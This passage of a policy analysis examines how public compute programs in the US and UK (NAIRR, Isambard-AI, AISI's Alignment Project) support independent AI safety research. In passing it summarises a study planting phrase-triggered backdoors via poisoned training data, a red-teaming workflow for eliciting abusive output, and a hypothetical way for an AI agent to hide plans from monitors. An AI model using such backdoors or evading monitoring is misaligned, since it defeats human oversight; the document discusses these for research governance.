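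How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a result. A red-teamer could publish an attack's success rate, describe the method in general terms, withhold the prompts, and reasonably claim that the result was open. Program staff would probably agree, but the researcher would be relying on their goodwill, and a cautious university lawyer might advise against applying at all. The first call did allow for one kind of closed result, letting researchers who expected to produce commercially valuable intellectual property arrange terms directly with a provider. It would be strange if there were no equivalent procedure for withholding details of an attack that still works.

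The Task Force itself used milder wording. It expected data, code and publications to be public "to the extent possible", and it allowed exceptions to its open-source rule for small businesses and protected data. Restoring that phrase would be the simplest change, but it is vague enough to excuse nearly anything. Researchers might use it to avoid releasing their code, and a company whose model had failed a test might press for the finding to count as hazardous and so be withheld. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the results.

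A narrow exception would deal with most of this. The award letter could name the items a team may hold back, such as prompts, answers or weights, and still require the team to publish what it tested and found. The time limit suggested earlier for withholding attack methods would work here too. Weights without safeguards could stay in a secure zone, where other approved researchers could run them to check the work. NAIRR staff should make these decisions with outside advice, and the company that built the model should not have a vote.

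### When the company under test sees the proposal

Every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects with resources. In September 2025 the providers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and several chip companies. If a researcher proposes to test one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI and its competitors may therefore learn of the plan before the test begins.

Involving the providers makes sense because a company that donates computing time or model credits will want to know how they will be used, and its engineers can tell whether a project will run on its systems. The published procedure puts the matching of projects to resources after peer review and does not mention a company veto. A company may notice testing on its own service anyway, once unusual requests arrive.

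The advance notice is still a problem for an independent test. The developer could fix the weakness that the researcher planned to measure, and the result would make the model look safer than it was. It could also decline the project by saying that its credits had run out or that another provider would be a better fit. Even if no company does either, a researcher who hopes to work with one later may choose a gentler question. That effect would be hard to detect, because the tougher proposal would never be written.

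As a partial remedy, NAIRR lets applicants who request only government-funded resources ask to keep their proposal hidden from non-government partners, according to Michael and Middelkoop. This works well for researchers studying open models on public GPUs, but it is much less useful to those testing closed models, because they must give up the donated access their tests depend on. They could request public GPUs confidentially and pay for the model queries themselves. In one sample application from the same briefing, a year's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $16,000, which a university lab might be able to afford but a small nonprofit might not.

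The confidentiality is also short-lived, because NAIRR posts each project's title, abstract, lead researcher and allocated resources on its website after making an award. A company that never saw the proposal can then read what the team plans to do.

Delaying the posting of the abstract until testing is over would help. NAIRR could also tell a provider how many credits a project needs and what safety precautions apply, without naming the weakness under study, and exclude the provider's representative from discussions of tests on the provider's own products. Companies might respond by donating less. NAIRR depends on their goodwill, and by September 2025 the offers from Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon and Google Cloud were already on pause. A modest public budget for buying model access at the normal price may therefore be more useful to evaluators than a larger donation.

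NAIRR has been building closer ties with its partners through Deep Partnerships, in which researchers collaborate with a company or nonprofit that offers its own project areas and follows its own review timetable. Red Hat Research's *Red Hat-IBM Research announce the selection of NAIRR Deep Partnership projects* lists an AI agent for analyzing time-series data among the projects. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes a project with Indiana University to remove identifying details from medical text. Neither subject gives the partner much reason to interfere. A partner would have more reason to interfere with a project to find faults in its own product, so such a project should go through the ordinary process.

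### OpenAI's million dollars

At the launch in January 2024, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minority students. OpenAI's pledge was the clearest commitment to safety research among the donations FedScoop described. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model.

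At $16,000 a project, $1 million would pay for about sixty projects, but it is unclear how many safety researchers benefited. OpenAI was still listed as a provider in September 2025, but the $16,000 example came from a team that wanted GPT-4o to answer questions from visitors to a public data website, which is not safety work. NSF does not mention the pledge in its two-year review, and the two safety projects it highlights used public supercomputers. Because OpenAI pledged "up to" $1 million, it could have kept its promise while giving very little. NSF could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how many credits each company's partners used and for what.

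Safety researchers needed more than money. Credits ordinarily buy black-box access to the commercial product, with its safeguards in place. NSF's public description mentions no safe harbor for red-teamers and no access to helpful-only models. OpenAI also gives credits to outside researchers through its own program, so some of the pledge's intended recipients may not have needed NAIRR.

### Conditions in other federal programs

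The lack of AI-specific safeguards in NAIRR's terms is typical of US research funding. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 notices of federal grant opportunities from between 2009 and 2024. They searched the notices for terms such as "machine learning" and read the 633 that matched. In 407 of these, the agency was funding AI or encouraging grant winners to use it. Only nine of the 407, about 2%, set review criteria or conditions specific to AI.

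Most of the nine either required applicants to disclose how they would use AI or discouraged its use. One of the more demanding came from the National Institute of Justice, which in 2018 required teams building tools against human trafficking to submit their prototypes for outside auditing. The study is only indirectly relevant to NAIRR. Its data excluded defense agencies. NSF and the National Institutes of Health, the biggest funders of basic research, were also missing, probably because both publish their notices elsewhere.

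Bateyko and Levy also show that agencies have to set conditions early, because they can rarely add rules once a grant has begun. For example, the housing department paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing, and some local officials used them with facial recognition to watch tenants. The officials had broken no rule, so the department could only ban automated surveillance in later grants.

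The Biden administration exempted grants from the AI risk rules that its agencies had to follow, but its biosecurity policy applied risk controls to grant funding. An AI project that could help someone design a pathogen may therefore face stricter rules for its biology than for its AI.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI using the department's data and computers, controls access more tightly. The November 2025 executive order that launched it requires the department to vet and authorize users and outside collaborators before giving them access. Skinner (2026) reports that the first round of funding shared up to $5 billion among 278 awards.

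Vetting of this kind could let researchers borrow a model that is too risky for NAIRR's open terms. Its value for safety work depends on what the checks cover. A background check can reveal ties to a hostile government, but it is little help in judging whether someone knows how to store dangerous model outputs. Vetting could also exclude foreign researchers and critics of the government, who may be among the more independent evaluators.

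NAIRR may soon have to decide how much of this vetting to adopt. Ashley Atkins, the deputy director of its new operations center, described the center as aligned with the Genesis Mission, according to Bruch. Applying the same vetting to every NAIRR user would be a mistake, since lighter checks like those at ACCESS are enough for open models. The center could instead require the stricter checks only for models or data that would be dangerous if misused, much as some federal sites already apply citizenship rules to particular resources.

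## The UK's Isambard-AI and AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British government's supercomputing service for AI researchers. The University of Bristol runs its main machine, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and the University of Cambridge runs a second machine, Zenith. Researchers apply for access to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder.

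AIRR's application routes offer GPU-hours, but no credits for commercial models and no funding. Safety researchers can use AIRR to train their own models or study open ones, but they must get access to closed models elsewhere. AIRR therefore avoids one of NAIRR's difficulties. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners, and none of them sells a leading closed model that an applicant might want to test.

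### A founding grant that lists safety first

Isambard-AI emphasised safety early on partly because the government announced the machine in September 2023, seven weeks before hosting an international AI Safety Summit. According to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), research on safety and trustworthiness became a priority for AIRR because of the summit. On the summit's first day, the science secretary announced £300 million for AIRR, three times the original budget, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*.

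The grant that paid for the machine runs from October 2023 to December 2029. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the grant terms, includes access principles with two purposes. The first is "AI safety research". The second is computing for universities, nonprofit research organizations, the wider academic community and public bodies, including the government's Frontier Model Taskforce. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute.

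The order of a two-item list is weak evidence of priority, but the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, which sets out the grant's purpose, has the same emphasis. It commits the money to "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", alongside general academic research. But neither schedule reserves a share of the machine for safety, so UKRI could probably allocate every GPU-hour to fusion and cancer research without breaching the grant.

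### What the later calls asked for

By the time the full machine opened in July 2025, the government was asking for other kinds of projects. Its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave researchers one week to propose short projects in fundamental AI research (especially "embodied AI", such as robots), biosciences, materials discovery, or defense and national security. An interpretability project might have counted as fundamental research, and a test of a model's hacking ability as national security. But only universities and public research organizations could apply, which ruled out safety nonprofits.

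A later call offered science projects between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours each. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) followed, with awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours. It named six priorities: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. UKRI defined the first broadly enough to include "development of novel algorithms and software tools", so an alignment researcher with a new training method could have applied. However, reviewers scored proposals partly on their fit with the priorities, and a project that only measures how models misbehave would have fitted poorly.

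The call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year if every GPU ran continuously. The full amount would be enough for 160 projects of the minimum size or five of the maximum. A project of the maximum size would get about 27 times the GPU-hours that the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed.

| Route | Award | Who can apply | Subject |
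|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | UK companies, charities, nonprofits and research organizations | Any AI research |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Small and medium-sized UK organizations | AI products before launch |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Academia, industry and the public sector | Six science priorities |
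| Sovereign AI (first round closed) | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Selected start-ups | Areas including "trust & assurance" |

Most of these figures come from the University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Sovereign AI, in the last row, is a £500 million government venture fund. Its phrase "trust & assurance" is the closest any of the larger routes comes to mentioning safety. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, Sovereign AI judges applicants partly on their growth plans. This may suit a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, but a group whose findings nobody will pay for has little chance.

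The change was deliberate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised to direct public compute toward national priorities, and separately promised guaranteed access for the AI Security Institute and the unit behind Sovereign AI. In effect, the government kept safety work at its own institute and stopped asking for it in open competitions.

This arrangement lets the institute's evaluators plan ahead without competing with cancer researchers for compute. But outside researchers are useful partly because they can check the institute's own work, which is often done with AI companies. Outside researchers now have to apply to calls written for other subjects, seek a grant from the institute's Alignment Project, or accept a small award.

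### The Gateway route

Gateway is the best route for a small safety group, and it has no closing date. UKRI designed it for newcomers and for people who need to test their code before a larger application, but it accepts nearly any AI research (UKRI, 2025). A member of the delivery team, which is made up of UKRI and government staff, gives each application a light review, checking whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the applicant's compliance information. Applicants should be using the machine within two months.

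If the researcher from the Ohio nonprofit worked for a charity in Leeds instead, one Gateway award would cover her whole study. Her fifteen training runs need about 6,300 GPU-hours on H100s, the same processor that Isambard-AI's chips contain, and she would finish with time to spare even on four GPUs.

Eligibility is also broader than at ACCESS or NAIRR. UK-registered companies of any size can apply, so an independent red-teamer could qualify by setting up a one-person company. However, the UK government requires all AIRR projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country.

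Organizations outside academia may have to pay part of the cost. UKRI's "fundamental research" category is open only to recognized research organizations, so a small charity would probably have to describe its work as industrial research or a feasibility study. In those categories, compute can make up at most 70% of a small organization's total project cost. If the charity's GPU-hours are worth £20,000, the project must cost at least £28,600, and the charity must fund the other £8,600. A few months of a researcher's salary would probably cover that.

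The larger problem is the gap between Gateway and the open access call, which started at 50,000 GPU-hours. Rapid Access goes up to 20,000 but is for product development. A nonprofit with a 30,000-hour experiment therefore has no obvious place to apply. It could split the experiment into several Gateway projects, if officials let it, or inflate the request to reach the open access minimum, which wastes public compute. Extending Gateway to 50,000 GPU-hours, with a slightly longer form for larger requests, would close the gap.

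### How much time safety researchers have received

Public figures do not show clearly how many AIRR projects are about safety. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that a government-commissioned evaluation of AIRR's early phase found 414 projects at 43 universities. Neither count separates out safety projects.

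The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* confirms that the AI Security Institute uses Isambard-AI, but the size of the institute's guaranteed share is unclear. Two of the ten projects in Bristol's anniversary article are on AI security, and the institute took part in both. The article gives GPU-hours for several of the other projects, ranging from 50,000 for financial forecasting to 1 million for a dementia start-up, but not for these two.

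Geodesic Research, a small safety group in Cambridge, tested whether training a model on a lot of text about dangerous AI makes it more dangerous. It trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on nearly identical data. The first was trained with extra documents in which AIs behaved badly, the second with extra documents in which they behaved well, the third with AI-related discussion filtered out, and the fourth on the ordinary data. Geodesic then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one good and one bad choice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%.

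The models were each trained on roughly 500 billion tokens of text, about a quarter as much as Meta's Llama 2. By the formula given earlier, each full training run takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 14,000 GPU-hours, so the four together need around 57,000 GPU-hours. Isambard-AI may have supplied more or less than this, because Geodesic also thanks another compute provider and trained further variants. But the estimate shows that an outside safety group, with the institute as a partner, could do work that needs far more compute than the Gateway limit allows.

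Even so, Geodesic did not have enough compute to repeat its training runs with different random starting points and rule out chance as an explanation for its results. Three runs of each model would have taken about 170,000 GPU-hours. That is an ordinary request for the open access call, but the call's priorities do not include Geodesic's research subject.

The other project was a joint study by the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They added malicious documents to language models' training data to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular phrase sets off. About 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried, though many people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) acknowledges Isambard-AI but does not state how much of the work ran there.

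Both studies produced results that matter to anyone who trains a model, so the machine has served its founding purpose at least sometimes. UKRI could show how often by publishing separate yearly totals for the institute and for outside safety projects.

Nvidia may soon provide more compute for AI safety work than AIRR's open calls do. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company promised $250 million of computing over five years for AI safety research in the UK. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, $50 million a year would buy 10 million GPU-hours, more than the entire budget of the open access call.

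### Fellow applicants as reviewers

For the open access call, UKRI used distributed peer review, in which applicants score one another's proposals. Each applicant received up to five proposals, and anyone who missed the deadline for scoring them had their own application rejected. UKRI divided the reviewers into separate pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor.

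UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. It allocated GPU-hours to the top tier first, and the middle tier could receive whatever was left. In both tiers UKRI could use "partial randomisation", drawing lots among proposals that had already passed a quality threshold. For example, if 2 million GPU-hours were available and each of these tiers requested 1.6 million, the top tier would receive its full request, leaving 400,000 for the middle tier. That would cover about a quarter of the middle tier's request, with the successful proposals chosen partly by lot.

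This system is quick. Applications closed on July 17, 2026, and projects could start from August 24, whereas NAIRR applicants may wait three months for a decision. The lottery also makes sense, because reviewers can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one but are much less reliable at ranking the good ones. Drawing lots stops small differences in taste from deciding the outcome. A safety proposal in a call full of medical and materials research could benefit from that if it reached the middle tier.

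Getting access is the hard part, because most of the reviewers want the same GPUs for fusion or drug discovery. They are also poorly placed to spot misuse, although the call asked them to consider ethics and responsible research, which NAIRR's six criteria do not. A materials scientist may notice that a project lacks ethics approval, but would struggle to judge whether a retrained language model could help someone make a weapon. UKRI and government staff make the final decision and could send such proposals to the AI Security Institute for a second opinion.

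Applicants must also share their plans with strangers, some of whom may work for companies. If a researcher proposes to attack a start-up's open model and the start-up has applied to the same call, its staff might review the proposal. This is unlikely, and much less likely than at NAIRR, where every provider has a seat on the matching committee. Letting applicants name organizations that should not see their proposal would further reduce the risk.

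Only a lecturer or equivalent can lead an academic project, so postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students cannot. This rule may exclude more safety researchers than the review does. ACCESS lets graduate students lead projects.

### Pausing projects for national needs

UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which now handles AIRR for the government, can pause any project in the open access call to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

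This power could be valuable for safety. If a new open model appeared to give useful help with biological weapons, the government could clear part of Isambard-AI within days and have the AI Security Institute test the model. The emergency reserve that the NAIRR Task Force proposed would leave some GPUs idle in quiet periods. A right to pause keeps them in use but disrupts whichever projects are running at the time.

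A pause mostly just delays a training experiment, because a well-written program saves its progress and can resume. The delay would matter more to a team with a conference deadline or a researcher on a short contract. Pauses may also become more common as the machine fills up. Salmon reports that AIRR's capacity met demand during the period the evaluation covered but that the evaluators already saw signs of strain, and Bristol describes every call so far as oversubscribed. The government plans to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, but that will not help current users.

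The call does not define what counts as an urgent national requirement, so an official could in theory use the clause to stall a project whose findings might embarrass the government or a company it has invested in. There is no sign that this has happened. A short public record of each pause and its reason would make it harder.

### Testing the content ban

Everyone must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* before using Isambard-AI. The contract is between the university and the user's employer, and it limits use to the project described in the researcher's application. The terms prohibit use for "illegal or immoral purposes", including theft, terrorism, pornography, violence and incitement to racial hatred. The same clause prohibits "offensive, obscene, abusive, menacing, defamatory or insulting behaviour".

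Suppose a red-teamer wants to find out how easily someone could get an open model to write racist threats. She runs three models on Isambard-AI. One writes thousands of manipulative requests, the model under test answers them, and the third scores the answers. If the attack works, her storage will hold a large amount of abusive text that only her team will read.

On a lenient reading, she has done nothing wrong. The clause prohibits certain purposes and behavior, but her purpose is to measure a weakness, and she has abused nobody. She can also point to the founding grant, parts of which Bristol attaches to the terms as schedules. The machine's stated purposes include AI safety research, so it would be odd for the terms to forbid one of the most common kinds.

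The terms can also be read strictly. They do not define "immoral" and contain no exemption for research. The indemnity clause refers to breaches by "you or your Material", and the terms define material to include everything a user's programs produce. A cautious university lawyer could conclude that the generated text itself breaks the rules, whatever its purpose. Users must also follow several outside policies, including the acceptable-use policies of Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, and of its Janet network. An exemption in one of these would not lift the ban in Bristol's own terms.

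The lenient reading will more likely be applied, because Bristol publicly promotes one project that trained models on stories about treacherous AIs and another that deliberately planted backdoors. But the AI Security Institute was involved in both projects, and neither needed racist threats or pornography, so a two-person nonprofit cannot be sure of the same tolerance.

Users may not send malicious software or try to breach the system's security, which creates a problem for cybersecurity tests. Running an AI agent that attacks a dummy network inside a sealed test environment would presumably be acceptable. But if the agent escaped, the researcher could not claim a good-faith exception, because the terms, like those of ACCESS, don't include one.

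Bristol could fix most of this by adding one sentence that allows a project to generate otherwise prohibited material if the application describes it and the material stays on the machine unless Bristol agrees to its release. A dishonest applicant might invent a study to get around the ban, but would gain little, because open models also run on rented GPUs. Until then, a red-teamer should describe the material plainly in the application and ask for written confirmation.

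### Suspension, halted programs and the indemnity

Bristol can suspend access as soon as it "seems" to Bristol or UKRI that a user is breaking the terms, even if the user interprets them differently. It then discusses the matter with the project's leader. To close an account, it must reasonably conclude that there has been a material breach, a security risk or possible harm to the system or other users. The terms promise a prompt response to complaints but provide no appeal. A two-week suspension would take up about a sixth of a three-month Gateway project.

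Bristol can also halt any program, or slow or stop a data transfer, to protect the system, other users or its own "legitimate interests". Any operator of a machine that runs AI agents needs this power because a person may have to stop an agent quickly. Bristol could also use it to keep dangerous weights from leaving, but only if someone noticed the transfer, because the terms do not require staff to check results before they leave, as a secure data centre would. "Legitimate interests" is broad enough to include the university's reputation, and Bristol separately reserves the right to sue users whose breaches damage that reputation.

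The indemnity adds a financial risk, because the user's institution must cover Bristol's costs if an outsider makes a claim over what the user did. If the red-teamer's files leaked and included false accusations against a real politician, the politician might sue Bristol, and her employer would have to pay. The terms do not cap what the institution might owe, but they cap Bristol's own liability at £1,000 in most cases. A large university has lawyers and insurance for such claims, but a small charity may have neither, and its trustees could reasonably refuse to sign.

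This indemnity is close to the opposite of a safe harbor. Bristol has some reason to require it, since the university cannot supervise 4,000 users and should not have to pay for their mistakes. A fair compromise would be to cap the indemnity for approved safety projects at an amount a small organization can insure against, as long as the researchers followed the plan in their application.

### National security and government access

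Users are "wholly responsible" for complying with British and American export controls, the UK's National Security and Investment Act, and government guidance on working safely with foreign partners. These duties apply to the project's output as well as to the people who use the machine. Users may transfer data only to and from locations that the university or UKRI has approved, and nationals of some countries face extra restrictions.

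These rules will hardly affect most safety researchers. They are a heavier burden for those who evaluate a model's knowledge of weapons, because a detailed, correct answer might count as controlled technology, and emailing it to a colleague in another country could then require a license. Under the terms, researchers must work out for themselves whether they need one. Universities usually employ someone who can help, and UKRI could offer the same help to nonprofits with projects of this kind.

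The terms for Isambard-AI exclude any work above OFFICIAL, the lowest of the British government's three security classifications. The AI Security Institute therefore cannot use Isambard-AI to test a model against secret information about nuclear or biological weapons.

Bristol may share details of a project, including its data and results, with UKRI and with any other part of government that has the legal power to demand them. UKRI also passes applications to BIST for assessment. Officials could therefore learn early about a project that studies an AI system the government uses.

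O'Malley's *Take back CTRL*, written before Isambard-AI opened, reported that the government planned for the AI Safety Institute to help approve projects and that the institute could examine their code, though the details were not settled. The access terms give the institute no such role. Bristol can still ask users about their material and share the answers with UKRI, so the institute could probably inspect a project through them if it had a specific concern. Inspecting everyone's code would be excessive, since most users study subjects such as proteins or cattle. For the few projects that remove a capable model's safeguards, a review by the institute's specialists would be a better check on proliferation risk than anything in the current process.

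### Sharing results

Researchers must share the "useful results" of all their work with the public and anyone else who could benefit. A stricter clause requires them to make all results freely available "for wider societal benefit". A red-teamer with a working attack could argue that publishing it would benefit nobody, but that argument would rely on a generous reading of the terms, as it would under NAIRR's publication rule.

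The terms are otherwise good for independent research. Users own what they produce unless they agree to something else, and neither Bristol nor UKRI asks to approve papers before publication. Papers only have to acknowledge the funding. Users also have a duty to share their results, which protects their ability to publish unwelcome findings, much as NAIRR's duty does.

### Commercial use

The terms ban "any commercial use" of Isambard-AI and do not allow research "for private or commercial consumption or gain". The founding grant has the same ban. Yet the government invites companies to apply, and Rapid Access is meant to help them develop products before launch. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards of up to 1 million GPU-hours for start-ups in which the state invests, presumably hoping they will make money.

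The most likely way to reconcile these is to distinguish developing a product from selling it. Schedule 4 defines research to include experimental development, an official category that covers work on new products. On this view, a start-up may train a medical model on Isambard-AI but may not use it to serve paying hospitals. The cost-sharing rules support this reading. Compute can make up at most 45% of a small company's costs for experimental development, compared with 70% for industrial research, so the company pays a larger share as its work gets closer to market.

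That interpretation fits "commercial use" well enough but is hard to reconcile with the ban on research for commercial gain, since commercial gain is the purpose of a venture-backed company. The grant dates from 2023, when the machine was planned for academic and public research, and its wording probably predates the current policy. Companies that win awards also accept separate terms from UKRI, which may resolve the conflict for them.

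The same confusion can affect safety groups. Many evaluation nonprofits earn part of their income by testing models for AI companies. If one develops a new test on Isambard-AI, publishes it, and later charges a company to run it, it is unclear whether the original research was for commercial gain. Bristol could remove the doubt by stating that users may develop and later sell a product or service, as long as they publish the research and run the paid work on other computers.

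## The Alignment Project: compute reserved for safety research

The Alignment Project is an international fund for AI alignment research, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with money from governments, charities and companies. It offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with cloud computing and credits for querying commercial models. Isambard-AI's founding grant lists safety research as a purpose but reserves none of the machine for it. The Alignment Project funds only safety research, so its applicants do not have to compete with fusion or drug discovery projects.

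### Sixty grants, and no second round

AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first awards. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 teams to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them, or fewer than one in thirteen applicants. The winners came from eight countries, according to the government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

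It is unclear how much of the £27 million has been awarded. The February announcements described it as available, while AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's home page, describes it as awarded in the first round. If all of it went to the first 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

Both February announcements also promised a second round in the summer. By August, the home page listed applications as closed and described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers cannot base their plans on a reserve that may open only once. Nvidia's promised $250 million of computing may fill part of the gap, but it is meant for research in the UK, whereas the Alignment Project accepted applicants from any country.

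### Money matters more than credits

AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) mentions a "substantial compute budget" with Amazon Web Services and other providers but doesn't state its size. The fund also offers dedicated hardware to projects that need it for security or safety, though most of its support is probably cash.

Small groups may need cash most. The nonprofit researcher in the earlier example needs about 6,300 GPU-hours to compare five training methods. At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs $31,500, which is less than the fund's smallest grant and less than a year of her salary. Unlike NAIRR, the Alignment Project covers all eligible costs, including salaries.

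The Alignment Project normally pays grants monthly in arrears. Under the standard grant agreement from DSIT, the science department that housed AISI when the fund opened, recipients must first spend the money, then submit a claim by the tenth working day of the next month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. A charity with a one-year grant of £300,000 could easily have spent £50,000 of its own money before the first payment arrives. AISI may pay one installment in advance only in exceptional cases.

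### What counts as alignment research

AISI's *Our priority research areas* accepts projects on either of two problems. The first, which researchers usually call AI control, is how to prevent an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to. The second is how to design systems that do not try to do such things. AISI divides these problems into questions for different disciplines, ordered roughly from theory to experiment, and considers ideas that are not on its list. It also accepts policy research and studies of new threats.

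Interpretability and alignment training fit this scope easily, but some other safety work does not. The danger has to come from a misaligned system, so a test of whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon fits awkwardly, because that danger comes from the user. AISI's *Grants* describes a separate Challenge Fund that covers misuse, with a lower cap of £200,000 per project. The Alignment Project does seek some kinds of evaluation. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for tests of models that might try to deceive their examiners, and for ways to assess work that people lack the time or expertise to check.

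Applicants begin with a short form that allows 500 words for the problem and 200 for the budget. AISI then assigns each shortlisted team a research sponsor, a staff member who spends three or four weeks helping to improve the proposal. This help is unusually generous and suits an economist or mathematician who has never worked on AI. Sponsors do not sit on the panel that assesses the final version.

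A proposal must pass five tests: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. None of them covers whether the work could also make models more capable or whether someone could misuse the results.

### What due diligence covers

The lead applicant needs an employment contract with a university, nonprofit or company for the length of the grant, which rules out most doctoral students. Independent researchers can still apply, and AISI may match them with an organization that will administer the money. ACCESS and NAIRR could offer similar matching, since both turn away anyone without an institution. Companies may receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

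AISI runs every applicant through Spotlight, a government tool for checking grant recipients, and verifies the organization's legal registration and finances. It also carries out anti-money-laundering checks and rejects applicants who appear insolvent or likely to commit fraud. The DSIT agreement also requires recipients to obey export controls and keep the money away from groups on terrorism and sanctions lists.

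These checks are designed to protect public money, not to assess whether a charity's staff can safely store a model that has no safeguards. This limitation matters little for a project on the economics of incentives, which may never use a dangerous model. For the few projects that do, AISI has reserved the right to make further checks, and could use it to require the kind of training and accreditation needed at secure data centres.

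### Publication, ownership and hazardous findings

The fund has no single rule on publication. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should ask the funder about its requirements before releasing results. Investors may have commercial reasons to keep some results private. This arrangement protects researchers less than the duty to publish at NAIRR or on Isambard-AI.

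DSIT's agreement covers only the projects that DSIT pays for, but its terms are fairly favorable to publication. Recipients do not need approval for research papers and can charge the cost of publishing to the grant. Researchers own what they produce. In return, the government gets a permanent, free license to use the material to support other projects, including the right to publish it or pass it on.

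The definition of confidential information could cause trouble because it includes anything "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". Recipients need permission to disclose confidential information only if it belongs to the government, so the definition should not block a paper about their own results. Ownership is less clear for an idea that came up in a monthly call with an AISI scientist.

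The other clause lets DSIT suspend or reclaim a grant if a recipient's employee brings the department into disrepute. The wording is probably boilerplate, but a paper showing that AISI's tests had missed a serious danger would embarrass the department. DSIT can also end any grant without cause on 30 working days' notice. A sentence saying that research published in good faith never counts as disrepute would remove most of the worry.

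The agreement has no clause on hazardous findings. Suppose a recipient discovers a reliable way for an AI agent to hide its plans from the software that monitors it. She is allowed to keep the method private, which NAIRR's rule might not allow, and her research sponsor could advise her. But the agreement does not specify whom she should warn or how long she should wait before publishing. The government's license also covers everything she produces, so officials could give the method to other projects without asking her. AISI describes the agreement as typically non-negotiable, so AISI would have to add such a clause itself. The clause could name a contact, limit how long a finding can be kept secret, and require her consent before anyone shares a working attack.

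### The case for reserving compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), makes the best-known argument for using compute as a policy tool. They argue that AI chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, owners can deny people access to them, officials can count them, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Governments can therefore influence which AI research happens by giving some kinds more compute, and safety research is a natural candidate.

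Safety research needs public support more than most research does. A company that makes its model more capable can sell the improvement, but if it discovers why models deceive people, its rivals and the public benefit too. Companies therefore have a reason to do less safety research than the public would want. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

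Companies have a poor record of keeping promises to reserve compute internally. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Open competitions are not a dependable substitute either, because their priorities can change, as when safety disappeared from AIRR's list.

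OpenAI has since argued, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, that leading companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and that independent teams are valuable for exploratory and conceptual work. If so, outsiders need salaries more than GPUs. The argument is partly true, but it also suits OpenAI, because it leaves the expensive experiments on its models to its own staff.

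Small outside groups can run large experiments too, as Geodesic did on Isambard-AI. Three runs of each of its models would take about 170,000 GPU-hours and cost $850,000 at the rate used above. One of the fund's largest grants could pay for that, with some money left for salaries.

The fund is still tiny compared with the industry. Quinn, reporting on OpenAI's contribution for the trade site Digit, asked whether investment in safety could keep pace with the industry's growth. If AISI spent the whole £27 million on computing at $5 per GPU-hour, it would get about 7 million GPU-hours. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI chips could deliver that in just over twenty minutes. A reserve this small cannot change the balance between safety and capability research, so its value depends on choosing projects that nobody else would fund.

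### Telling safety research from capability research

The main objection to a reserve is that officials may be unable to tell what belongs in it. The usual example is training models on human preferences. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular commercial products. Researchers could also relabel ordinary projects as safety work to gain access to the reserve.

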